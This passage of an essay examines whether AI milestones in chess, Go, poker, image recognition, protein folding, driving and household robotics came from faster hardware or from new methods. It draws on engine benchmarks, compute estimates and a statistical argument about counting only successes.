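The least certain part of this estimate is the 2850 rating. Regan points out that games between computers do not connect to the human rating system, and there were no human opponents in these experiments. If the computer rating lists are 100 points too high, Stockfish would need up to about twice the compute, which would shift the date by a couple of years but not change the main result. Deep Blue could search 36 billion positions in three minutes, about 450,000 times as many as Stockfish would have needed. The saving in compute is smaller than that, because the two programs did different amounts of work on each position.

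Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, tested a claim made that year by a grandmaster and another strong player that chess programs had improved over the previous decade only because computers were faster. The test matched the newest version of Komodo, running on a smartphone, against Deep Shredder 10, a top program of 2006, running on a desktop about 50 times as fast. The phone won 5–1, with four wins and two draws. Six games is very few, the 2006 program may not have used the newer processor efficiently, and the article appeared on the site of a company that sells Komodo. Still, if software had not improved, the desktop should have won easily with such a large advantage in speed.

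People have also lost to small machines. At the 2009 Mercosur Cup in Buenos Aires, the handheld program Pocket Fritz 4 scored 9½ out of 10 against opponents far weaker than Kasparov. The grandmaster standard at the event was 7.3 points. HIARCS, whose software Pocket Fritz 4 ran, counts this as the third time a handheld had passed the grandmaster standard.

### Old programs on new machines

Slowing a new program down answers only half of the question. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explained why in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment. He attributed progress in chess to three sources: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. People write new programs for fast machines and high levels of play, so a comparison at today's level counts that adaptation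 as software progress, although it would have been of little use in 1995.

Christiano proposed two matches between an old chess program and a new one. The first runs the old program on the hardware of its time and finds how little compute the new program needs to beat it. This measures how much better programmers have become at writing chess programs for old hardware. The second runs the new program on modern hardware and finds how much compute the old program needs to catch up. This measures the same improvement plus the gain from adapting software to modern hardware. The two results could differ widely. In Christiano's illustration, the new program wins with 1% of the old hardware, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware.

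hippke tried the second match in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), with Rebel 6, a commercial program of the 1990s, against current Stockfish on the same modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. That makes the gap impossible to measure, since a program that loses every game could be 800 points behind or 1,500. It does show that new hardware was nowhere near enough to bring a 1990s program up to the modern level.

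Comparing two versions released closer together, Stockfish 3 (2013) and Stockfish 13 (2021), gave usable numbers. Good desktop processors became about eight times as fast between those years, but Stockfish 3 needed 32 times the compute (range 30 to 35) to match Stockfish 13, so faster hardware alone could not make up for the improvements in the software. Eight times the compute raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. Stockfish 13 was 379 points stronger than Stockfish 3 on a public rating list and 631 points stronger in the Stockfish developers' own tests, so hippke concluded that compute explained 30–50% of the progress and algorithms 50–70%.

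That conclusion overstates hardware's share. Both rating differences compare the versions on equal machines, so they measure only software progress, and the 189 points from hardware should be added to them. Hardware then accounts for 189 of 568 points, or a third, on the public list, and 189 of 820, or 23%, on the developers' figures. All the games were very fast, at 30 seconds or less, so the split might be different at tournament speed.

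A week or so earlier, in the comments on Christiano's post, hippke had estimated that algorithms accounted for about 70% of the progress over the last 25 years and compute for about 30%. The comment first had these shares reversed, which hippke corrected when Christiano asked about them. The estimate compared 700 points of software gain over about eight years with 375 points from hardware, at 70 points per doubling of compute. But at that rate, 375 points corresponds to a 40-fold increase in compute, not the 400-fold increase given in the comment. Another commenter objected that the 700 points came from Stockfish playing itself, which exaggerates gains. The split agrees well enough with the test of Stockfish 3 and 13, but it is a guess for the other 17 years.

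Later, hippke reran Rebel 6 against Stockfish 13 on rented servers and gave up on a fixed percentage split between hardware and software. The explanation given in the discussion under *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* is that an old program gains less and less from each doubling of computing power, so the share of progress due to algorithms grows with the number of years between the programs. This seems right, and it explains why reasonable people have arrived at such different splits. In Belle's day, a tenfold increase in speed could gain an unchanged program hundreds of rating points. By the 2010s, the same increase gained Stockfish well under a hundred points at its normal speed, and most further progress had to come from programmers.

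*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes the same kind of test, with a similar result, for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a complicated logical formula true. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware. Grace warned against generalizing too freely from cases like these. People tend to measure progress where it is fast and easy to measure, so well-documented tasks probably show more software progress than typical ones.

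### One task, several thresholds

The table shows how much the compute threshold for champion-level chess, and the year it became affordable, depended on the method.

| Method | Compute for play at Kasparov's level | When it became affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | 200 million positions per second on special chips | 1997, to IBM |
| PC programs of the mid-2000s | An ordinary desktop PC | About 2006 |
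| Stockfish 8 (2016), first estimate | 68 MIPS | 1994, on a desktop |
| Stockfish 8 (2016), revised estimate | About 80,000 positions per move | 1997 or somewhat earlier, on a desktop |

AI Impacts supports the date in the second row, noting that the program Rybka 1.2 passed the highest human rating on the Swedish list in 2006.

The lag between sufficiently fast hardware and Deep Blue's win is zero by definition if the threshold is Deep Blue's own speed. It is at least three years if the threshold is the first estimate of the speed Stockfish 8's method needs, 68 MIPS. Desktops reached that speed in 1994, but laboratory supercomputers had passed it long before. Even on the revised estimate, which puts the desktop date level with Deep Blue's win, a supercomputer would have been fast enough years earlier. If we count only desktops, PCs were fast enough for champion-level chess about nine to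 twelve years before there were programs good enough to show it.

Those years were a hardware overhang, but nobody could have measured it at the time, because the size of an overhang becomes clear only after somebody writes the better program. A programmer in 1994 saw PCs losing to grandmasters in serious games and could not tell that the PC was already fast enough. The overhang can also grow again whenever somebody writes an even better program. By August 2020, Stockfish 11 was already about 150 points stronger than Stockfish 8 at modern speeds. hippke suspected that little was left to gain on very slow machines, and guessed that the total reduction in the computing power needed would stay below a factor of a thousand. A forecaster who estimates a threshold from the best current method should therefore treat the estimate as an upper limit.

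Some of the progress credited to software also depended on better hardware, which programmers used to develop and test their programs. Stockfish's developers test each change by playing thousands of fast games, and programmers now set the weights in evaluation functions through large-scale testing. A 1994 desktop might have been able to run Stockfish 8, but hardware still held programmers back that year because they did not have the machines that others later used to develop it. Christiano wanted to exclude, or at least measure, any knowledge in a modern program that had taken more compute to produce than people could have afforded in the old program's day.

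The threshold also depends on the time allowed per move. A program that needs 80,000 positions to choose a move must search about 3,600 per second if it has 22.5 seconds, 450 per second if it has three minutes, and one per second if it has a day. But searching one position per second would not make a machine the champion of correspondence chess, because its opponents would also have days for each move. Strong players use extra time to follow the few important lines very deeply, while a program that searches nearly everything gains little depth from it. Machines probably did not overtake the best correspondence players until some time after Deep Blue's win.

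## Which other tasks fell when the hardware arrived?

For any other task, we can ask when somebody published the method that finally worked, when researchers could afford hardware able to run it, and when a machine matched the best people. If the method was decades old and success came soon after the hardware, then a lack of hardware was delaying progress. If laboratories had fast enough machines for years before anyone thought of the method, then the delay came from not having the method.

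AI researchers rarely had the best machines, so many years could pass between the first computer fast enough for a task and the first one they could use. Moravec estimated that computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the machines running AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Funding shrank, more groups shared it, and they bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. Chess was the main public exception, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity.

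### Checkers and backgammon

Epstein wrote in 1999 that programs played many board games as well as the best people or better. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) credits superhuman play in chess, checkers and Othello to the same approach, in which the program searches ahead, stops before the end of the game and scores the position it has reached.

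In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program at IBM that adjusted its own scoring weights and, according to Moravec, beat a Connecticut champion. It was far below the world's best. Jonathan Schaeffer's Chinook took the world title in 1994, the year Google's *AlphaGo* gives for the fall of checkers. But the champion, Marion Tinsley, had withdrawn because of illness after six draws, so 1996, the date Schaeffer uses, is safer. Chinook combined alpha-beta search, by then over thirty years old, with faster computers and endgame databases. Checkers therefore looks much like chess, though few people worked on it, and a bigger effort might have succeeded a little earlier.

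Faster search helps much less in backgammon. Each turn starts with a roll of two dice, with 21 possible results and about 20 ways to play each, so looking one ply further multiplies the work by about 400. Good play depends on judging positions. In 1979 a program by Hans Berliner won a short match against the world champion, Luigi Villa, but the program had luckier rolls, and Berliner's own analysis showed that Villa had played better.

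Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, written at IBM in the early 1990s, learned to judge positions by playing against itself. It used a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a large number of adjustable weights, to estimate each side's chance of winning. After each move, it adjusted the weights to bring its previous estimate closer to the new one, and at the end of the game it adjusted them toward the actual result. Richard Sutton had published this technique, temporal-difference learning, in 1988. After as many as 1.5 million games on IBM workstations, TD-Gammon played at close to the level of the world's best players. Silver and colleagues cite work from 1996 that reached superhuman play by also playing each position to the end many times with simulated dice and averaging the results.

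The effects of hardware and method are hard to separate here. Tesauro's previous program was trained on similar machines but learned from expert moves, and it was clearly weaker, so the training method mattered. But training the newer program took weeks on a workstation, and would have taken many months on the 1-MIPS machines that most AI groups had a few years earlier.

### Go and the hundred-year forecast

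In July 1997, less than three months after Kasparov's defeat, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times in *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go ..." He added that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months.

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory. A player has about 200 moves to consider in an average position, against 35 in chess. Even with perfect alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by √200, or about 14, compared with six in chess. Searching 14 plies means examining about 200^7 positions, or roughly 10^16. The New York Times calculated that a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half for each move.

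Cutting a year and a half to three minutes takes about 260,000 times Deep Blue's speed, or 18 doublings, so a forecaster assuming 18 months per doubling could have predicted the necessary machine for around 2024. That machine still would not have played well, because nobody could write the evaluation function. Counting pieces gives a fair idea of who is winning at chess, but not at Go, where all the stones are alike and a single one can decide whether a large group lives or dies. David Fotland gave his program, one of the best of the time, 1,100 patterns and about 200 strategic ideas so that it would need to consider only five or ten moves per turn, but it was still weak. Cazenave concluded in an older survey of computer Go that the standard methods were useful but would not produce a strong program, and that Go needed new ones.

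One such method, Monte Carlo tree search, arrived in 2006. The program follows the moves that have done best so far until it reaches a new position, then plays quick, largely random moves to the end of the game. It adds the result to the record of every position along the way and starts again. Over thousands of repetitions, it spends more of its time on the moves with good records. The method needs no evaluation function, because the program can simply count the score of a finished game.

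Thompson and colleagues credit this method with bringing programs to the rank of advanced amateur on a small 9 × 9 board. In August 2009 the program Fuego, which knew only the rules, played the professional Chou on the small board. Its developers judged in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* that it was playing like a grandmaster. Progress was slower on the full board. When AlphaGo appeared, the strongest open-source program simulated 100,000 games per move and had the rank of a decent amateur.

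AlphaGo, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, added two neural networks to this search. The policy network suggests moves. Silver and colleagues first trained it to predict strong players' moves in 30 million positions from an online server, and it was right 57% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier system. They then improved a copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When they trained it on whole human games, it memorized the results, so they generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. The value network's estimates were then nearly as accurate as playing positions out with the strong policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

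So the search could consider fewer moves and stop sooner. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history, 4–1 in March 2016. Hut had estimated that this would take a hundred years, but it took nineteen. Specialists had also been too cautious, since Silver and colleagues note that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away.

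### How much of AlphaGo was hardware?

AlphaGo used a lot of hardware. According to the *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, training the value network took a week on 50 GPUs, graphics processors that do many calculations at once. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the machine that beat Lee Sedol had roughly 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power, though they had to guess how to count its processors. Yet AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Together, these figures imply that AlphaGo spent roughly ten million times as much computation on each position. Deep Blue's approach would have used the same hardware to evaluate more positions.

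Silver and colleagues also ran AlphaGo on machines of different sizes. The large version, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, won 77% of its games against a version with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. Under the Elo formula, 22 to 25 times the hardware gave a lead of about 210 points, or around 150 points per tenfold increase. The smaller version won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. That comparison is a little unfair because the other programs did not use GPUs, but the new method clearly added far more strength than the larger machine did.

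Thompson and colleagues found that among Go programs since 1990, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 246 Elo points. Like the chess slope, this figure reflects both hardware and better programming. Compute explained only 49% of the variation in strength in Go, against 88% in chess, as one would expect if much of the progress in Go came in jumps from new methods.

AlphaGo could not have run in 1997, because nobody could then have trained networks of that size in a reasonable time. But the hardware it needed to play soon shrank, as it had in chess. Around New Year 2017, a later version won 60 games in a row against professionals online, running on a single machine with four of Google's own AI chips.

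Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how training can replace search. He used Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, because it has simple rules and can be played on a board of any size. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learns only from games against itself. On the largest board, each tenfold increase in training compute let a program play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search compute, until it was searching only one position.

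A learned game program therefore has no single compute threshold. A laboratory that does a hundred times as much training may get the same play from a machine about 200 times slower. So two forecasters could give different dates for "enough hardware" because one looked at the machine that runs the program and the other at the machines that trained it.

Jones also estimated a threshold in advance, which the hardware argument needs and usually lacks. The curves from small boards predicted those for larger boards well. Each extra row multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, and over the useful range a tenfold increase in training compute added 500 Elo points. There were no sudden jumps. But this worked with one existing method on versions of the same game. Simple rules also don't make a game easy for programs, which overtook people at Hex on large boards only in 2020.

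### Poker on a $144 budget

The kind of search that beat Kasparov fails in poker because players can't see each other's cards. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, explain why with a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which one player chooses first but keeps the choice secret. If a program playing first looks one move ahead and assumes that its opponent will pick at random, all three choices look equally good, so it may as well always play Rock. An opponent who notices will always play Paper. Searching faster doesn't help, because the value of a choice depends on how often the program makes it, just as the value of a bluff in poker depends on how often a player bluffs.

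Early poker programs relied mainly on hand-written rules and rough estimates of equilibrium play, according to *SpinGPT* (2025). Counterfactual regret minimization, the technique that replaced them, dates from 2007. The program plays against itself, starting at random. After each hand, it works out how much more it would have won by acting differently at each decision. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called the regret, and in later hands it chooses actions with high regret more often. In a two-player game, its average strategy approaches one that cannot lose in the long run, whatever the opponent does.

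No-limit Texas hold'em for two players has about 10^161 decision points, too many for a program to work through, so it has to treat similar cards and bets as identical. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, found that this simplification was not enough to beat the best players. Their program, Libratus, also recalculated its strategy in finer detail as each hand developed, without giving its opponent a new weakness to exploit. Earlier methods with this safeguard had played worse in practice than methods without it, until Brown and Sandholm improved them. Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017.

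At that point, poker could easily have looked like a hardware success. Libratus used about 15 million core hours to prepare its strategy (a core hour is one processor core running for an hour) and 1,400 cores during play, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019). *DeepStack* (2017) reports that a rival program of the same name used over 175 core years, or about 1.5 million core hours, to produce training examples for just one of its networks.

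Within two years, most of that computation was unnecessary. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) presents Modicum, which prepared its strategy in 700 core hours and played on four cores. It beat two earlier top programs, one of which had used about two million core hours. It lost to both when its search during play was switched off. The search stopped partway through the hand but allowed for several ways the opponent might play from there, which removed the Rock-Paper-Scissors problem.

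Brown and Sandholm extended this idea to six players in Pluribus. It computed its strategy in eight days on one 64-core server, using 12,400 core hours, which they estimated would cost $144 at cloud prices. Libratus had used about 1,200 times as many core hours for an easier game. Pluribus played on 28 cores and beat elite professionals in 2019, although *SpinGPT* notes that one of them finished about even.

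If the price of computing halves every two years, the $144 of computing that prepared Pluribus in 2019 would have cost about $4,600 in 2009 and $150,000 in 1999. With a halving every 18 months, it would have cost about $15,000 and $1.5 million. At a generous 10 billion instructions per second for each core, the preparation took about 4.5 × 10^17 instructions. By Moravec's figures, one of the largest supercomputers of 1998 could have done that in about two days, and such machines could have a terabyte of memory, about twice what Pluribus needed. These estimates leave out failed experiments and the machines needed for live play, so the real bill would have been higher. Even so, a university department could have afforded the hardware for superhuman six-player poker about ten years before the method existed.

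### Print and speech

Moravec's examples outside games are closer to everyday work. By the end of the 1980s, when common computers ran at 10 MIPS, good programs for reading printed and typewritten text began to appear. They relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In speech recognition, a group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II in 1992 on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of additional signal-processing circuits. It could recognize several thousand words from new speakers, having learned from hundreds of hours of recordings made by thousands of volunteers.

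One of his less familiar examples is mathematical proof. In 1996 the program EQP proved a conjecture by Herbert Robbins that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. The proof took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS it would have taken almost five years, longer than most people would leave a program running in the hope of finding a proof.

The dates fit the hardware well, but the programs for reading print and recognizing speech had only become useful. Sphinx II was still far worse than a human listener. In 2016, Microsoft researchers reported that a system made about as few mistakes as professional transcribers on a standard set of telephone conversations. By then, deep neural networks had replaced much of the older statistical method. If the standard is human performance, as it was in chess, speech recognition took 24 years longer than Moravec's example suggests.

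### Photographs

Image recognition is probably the best case for the hardware argument outside board games. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small pattern detectors all over an image, to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Training took three days on a workstation, and the network misread about 5% of new digits. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto entered AlexNet, a much larger convolutional network, in a contest to label photographs in 1,000 categories. The right label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

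Training AlexNet took an estimated seven million times as much computation as training LeCun's network. Training takes about six operations per connection for each example. LeCun's network had about 65,000 connections and went through 7,291 digits 23 times, which comes to 6.5 × 10^10 FLOP. AlexNet used roughly 700 million connections per image and went through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times, which comes to 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP. This took less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games, but would have taken nearly 60,000 years on LeCun's workstation.

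The Toronto group had also improved the method, with simpler artificial neurons that trained faster and a technique that reduced memorization. They also needed ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that appeared in 2009. But the basic design was 23 years old, and the group wrote that faster GPUs and larger datasets would be enough to improve their results. In 2015 networks got below the 5.1% error rate of a person who had practiced on the contest's categories. This compared them with one person on one benchmark, and did not show that they could see as well as people do.

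### Proteins

A protein is a chain of chemical units that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the chain. People cannot do this by eye, so the sensible benchmark is laboratory measurement. In a contest held every two years, organizers score predictions from 0 to 100 against unpublished structures determined in laboratories. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92 in 2020, and the organizers regarded scores around 90 as comparable to experiment.

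Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in compute went with 6.7 more points on this scale, and that compute explained 87% of the variation. The evidence is thin because they found compute figures for only five systems in about 200 papers, and they had to estimate the figure for the first AlphaFold from an imitation of it. With so few systems, two good methods that happened to use a lot of compute could produce the whole trend.

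DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of its AI chips for about eleven days. Thompson and colleagues put the computation at 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which seems a bit high, since the chips at full speed would have done about 7.5 × 10^21 in that time. Neither amount was extraordinary for the company, which in 2017 had used 5,000 chips of an earlier type just to generate AlphaZero's practice games. It had enough computing power to train AlphaFold 2 about three years before it had the design. The network also learned from around 170,000 known protein structures, which laboratories had been collecting since the 1970s and which no computer could have replaced.

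### From beginner to champion

All the dates for games refer to beating the best players. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, written for AI Impacts, asked how long machines had taken to reach that level from a beginner's. Chess took about four decades and backgammon about two, while Go and poker seemed to be following a similar course to chess. The clearest exceptions were easy tasks such as arithmetic and simple board games.

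Chess ratings explain why programs took so long to progress from amateur to champion level. If a beginner is rated about 1000, Kasparov was rated 1,850 points higher. At 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, closing that gap takes more than seven factors of ten, or 38 years if speed doubles every 18 months. Because people's abilities vary so widely, hardware does not reach "human level" at a single moment. A program that plays like a casual amateur and one that beats the champion are both human-level in some sense, and in chess they came about thirty years apart. Anyone who expects general AI "soon" after the hardware arrives therefore needs to specify whose ability the hardware must match.

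Grace thought that general AI would probably also take some time to go from the least skilled paid work to AI research, though she gave reasons for doubt. By her very rough estimate from brain sizes, doubling a human brain might add 300 Elo points at chess, compared with 30 to 60 for doubling a chess program's hardware. If general AI gained as much from extra compute as brains seem to gain from extra size, it would cross the human range faster. She called the correlations behind the brain estimate problematic.

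Programs can also cross part of the range of human skill quickly. Grace wrote in January 2015 that Go programs were not yet superhuman but were getting close. They had taken about four decades to become strong amateurs, and one beat Lee Sedol fourteen months after her article. In the photograph contest, the best error rate fell from about 26% to below 5% in roughly four years. Slow progress came mostly from running a known method on steadily faster machines, while fast progress came when a new method could use existing hardware.

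### Hardware, method or both

| Task | Decisive method | Hardware affordable to researchers | Level of the best people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Alpha-beta search, about 1960 | About 1990 | 1994 to 1996 (solved in 2007) |
| Backgammon | Temporal-difference learning, 1988 | About 1990 | Early to mid-1990s |
| Go | Tree search, 2006; with deep networks, 2015 | Early 2010s | 2016 |
| Poker, two players | Regret minimization, 2007; improved recalculation during play, 2017 | About 2017, for Libratus | 2017 |
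| Poker, six players | Limited-depth search, 2018 | About 2009 | 2019 |
| Printed text | Hand-made letter detectors, by the 1980s | Late 1980s | Useful by about 1990 |
| Speech | Statistical models, 1970s; deep networks, about 2010 | Early 1990s; about 2010 | Useful in 1992; human level on one test in 2016 |
| Photographs | Convolutional networks, 1989 | About 2010 | 2015, on one benchmark |
| Protein structure | AlphaFold 2's network, 2020 | About 2017 | 2020, against laboratory measurement |

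Several of these dates could be off by a few years, the hardware dates most of all.

Hardware was the main limit in checkers, printed text and photographs. The basic methods had long existed, and they succeeded within about five years of the arrival of machines that could run them properly. In six-player poker and protein structure, researchers lacked the method. Go, backgammon and speech needed both better hardware and new methods. So did Libratus, which played two-player poker, although later programs show that a better method would have removed most of its need for hardware.

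The sorting depends on which method counts as decisive. If AlexNet's improvements to training were essential, photo recognition belongs with Go. If Monte Carlo tree search was the real breakthrough in Go and the networks a refinement, Go moves closer to the hardware cases, because its method dates from 2006 and had to wait for GPUs. Poker is harder to reclassify, because until 2018 nobody had a way of searching with hidden cards that was sound and required little computation, though computers that could have run one had existed for years.

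## Did the hardware cause the success, or does it only look that way afterwards?

Computers succeeded with checkers, printed text and photographs, each within about five years of adequate hardware becoming available, as we would expect if slow hardware had been the obstacle. But several other causes could have produced the same dates, and each implies a different forecast for the next task.

### What else could produce the pattern

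Workable methods may already have existed and lacked only the hardware to run them. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, claimed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems but had no computers fast enough for them. He compared this to flight, which is very hard with a weak engine, and concluded, "With enough power anything will fly." If he was right, an old method should succeed on new hardware with few changes. LeCun's network design came close to doing so on photographs.

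Moravec also expected faster machines to help researchers find methods by letting them try rival schemes and compare the results. Then the hardware can arrive before any working method exists, and the lag depends on how many attempts it takes to find one. Suppose a laboratory can just afford one full-sized training run, but needs 100 to find a design that works. If the price of computing halves every two years and the budget stays the same, 100 runs become affordable after 6.6 halvings, or about 13 years. The successful design may need far less compute than the search for it, as happened with Stockfish and Pluribus.

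Hardware can also arrive because success already looks near. Once a company thinks it can win, it pays for special machines and hires people, and the win soon follows. Chess machines sped up by an average of 38% a year, a rate that would have made Belle about 90 times as fast between 1983 and 1997. Deep Blue was 1,250 times as fast as Belle, thanks to IBM's money and Hsu's chips. The extra factor of 14 equals about eight years of average growth, so without IBM the champion might have lost around 2005. That is close to 2006, when programs on ordinary PCs passed the best human rating. IBM's spending probably moved the date by most of a decade, and a forecaster looking only at the hardware trend could not have foreseen it.

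Two more explanations give hardware a smaller role. Large datasets may have appeared at about the same time as fast machines, and faster machines might have achieved little without them. Or the pattern may come from the choice of examples, because people collect stories about tasks that machines have mastered. Several of these explanations can apply to the same success. AlexNet, for example, combined an old design with new graphics cards and a new dataset.

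### Did the data arrive last?

In 2016 the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued that datasets might be what limits progress in AI. For six famous advances, he measured how long each came after its main algorithm and after its main dataset. These are the delays he gave in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*:

| Advance | Years after the algorithm | Years after the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
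| Deep Blue, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson at the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet at labelling photographs, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari-playing program, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

He concluded that the algorithms behind breakthroughs often sit in the literature until somebody has a good dataset to use them on.

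Six cases are few, and all are successes. A fair comparison would include large datasets that produced no breakthrough. Wissner-Gross also gave no dates for hardware. Research teams usually work on recent machines, so the delays between new hardware and breakthroughs would probably be short too. The delays he lists suggest that the algorithm was rarely the last thing to arrive, but we can't tell from them whether data or computing power was.

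Some of the entries are also doubtful. Google gathered its translation text in the same year as the result. A team that collects its own data will succeed soon after the data are ready, whatever held it up before. Deep Blue used its 700,000 grandmaster games to guide its openings, but most of its strength came from search and evaluation. The Atari "dataset" was a collection of games, so DeepMind's program had to produce its own experience by playing them, which takes compute. Speech recognition did not match people in 1994. If we count to Microsoft's result in 2016, the delay after the dataset grows from 3 years to 25 and the average delay from 2.7 to 6.3, although Microsoft used newer methods and more data.

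Image recognition is a better test because researchers used the same collection of photographs, ImageNet, for years. The collection made the ImageNet contest possible, but error rates kept falling after 2012 without a new dataset, so most of the later gains must have come from something other than the data. The research group Epoch AI analysed about a hundred vision models tested on ImageNet and estimated that every nine months, better algorithms contribute the equivalent of doubling the compute.

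Wissner-Gross also suggested that the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might already be enough for machines to pass standardized exams within a few years, if researchers trained them on the right data. Language models were passing many such exams by 2023, as he predicted, but better data alone would not have been enough. The models used the transformer, a network design from 2017, and much more compute. Epoch AI puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 2,400 times the largest training run it lists for 2018.

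### Judging the threshold by the winning machine

Teams attempting a hard task tend to use the fastest machine they can get. Some tasks might need only a clever idea and very little computing power. If somebody has the idea for such a task in 1990, the program will succeed on a 1990 machine, but if nobody has it until 2010, the program will run on a machine about a thousand times faster. Either way, the success will come just as computers reach the winning machine's speed, and people will be tempted to credit the hardware. The lag between reaching that speed and succeeding is zero by construction, as it was for Deep Blue.

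Poker shows how large the error can be. In 2017, an estimate that took the computation used to prepare Libratus as the threshold would have been at least 1,200 times too high, as Pluribus showed two years later. If computing power doubles every two years, an error of that size puts the date when hardware became sufficient about twenty years too late, and makes the lag between that date and success about twenty years too short.

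Running the winning method on smaller machines afterwards, as hippke did for chess, gives a better estimate of the hardware needed, but it is still only an upper limit. The hardware dates for photographs and proteins are also based on what the successful systems used, so some of the short lags between hardware and success may be artificial.

### Forgetting the tasks that stayed hard

Correct thresholds do not help if the list of tasks contains only successes. Suppose that machines master a task on average 20 years after adequate hardware arrives, and that an unsolved task has the same chance of falling in every year. If the average lag is m and the hardware arrived T years ago, then

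share of tasks already mastered = 1 − e^(−T/m)

average lag among those tasks = m − T/(e^(T/m) − 1)

With m = 20 and T = 10, machines have mastered 39% of the tasks, with an average lag of 4.6 years. Someone who studied only these successes would expect machines to master the next task within about five years of its hardware becoming available, but the true average is twenty. The observed average leaves out the longest waits because they have not finished yet, a problem statisticians call censoring.

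Driving, housework and bridge are three tasks that a list of famous victories leaves out.

### Self-driving cars

In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in Navlab 5, a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of about 2,850 miles. They worked the accelerator and brakes. The steering program ran on a portable workstation, so computers could easily have seemed nearly powerful enough to drive a car.

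A human steered for the other 1.8% of the trip, about 50 miles. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 80 million miles. A driverless car has to handle events so rare that the researchers could have crossed the country many times without encountering them. A chess program can win a match by playing better on average, but a car that drives well on average is useless if it hits a pedestrian every thousand miles.

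Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 25 years after Navlab's trip. By September 2026 it served 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The state regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). But the cars work only within set areas, which the company enlarges step by step. In October it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Computers can therefore drive if that means carrying passengers around a city, but 31 years after Navlab's trip they still cannot drive everywhere a competent person can.

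Developers of self-driving cars always had adequate vehicles. More compute certainly helped them, because modern systems recognize pedestrians and traffic with neural networks that a 1995 workstation could not have run. The hardest part was reliability, which also made data scarce, since engineers need a great many miles to find the rare events that matter. Even heavy spending didn't solve the problem quickly. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its robotaxi company, Cruise, before giving up on the service in 2024.

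### Household chores

Housework is further behind. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) rated robots on individual tasks in February 2026. Of the six household tasks, folding laundry and tidying a bedroom were the most advanced. Robots did both fairly reliably and had some success in unfamiliar homes. Cooking was the least advanced, since no robot had attempted a whole recipe such as pasta. Warehouse robots already picked up varied objects with over 99% reliability, but a company can arrange a warehouse around its robots. Navigation came first because it tolerates small errors. A robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

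The BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual contest in simulated homes, gives the clearest measure of progress. Each task, such as cooking a meal, takes several minutes and many steps. In 2025 the winning team completed 12.4% of its attempts in the final test, which covered 50 tasks, according to the contest's *Challenge Leaderboard*. In 2026 the contest doubled the number of tasks and shortened the time limit. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second-placed team still completed 41.2%. That is very fast progress for one year, but a robot that fails more than half the time is too unreliable for household use.

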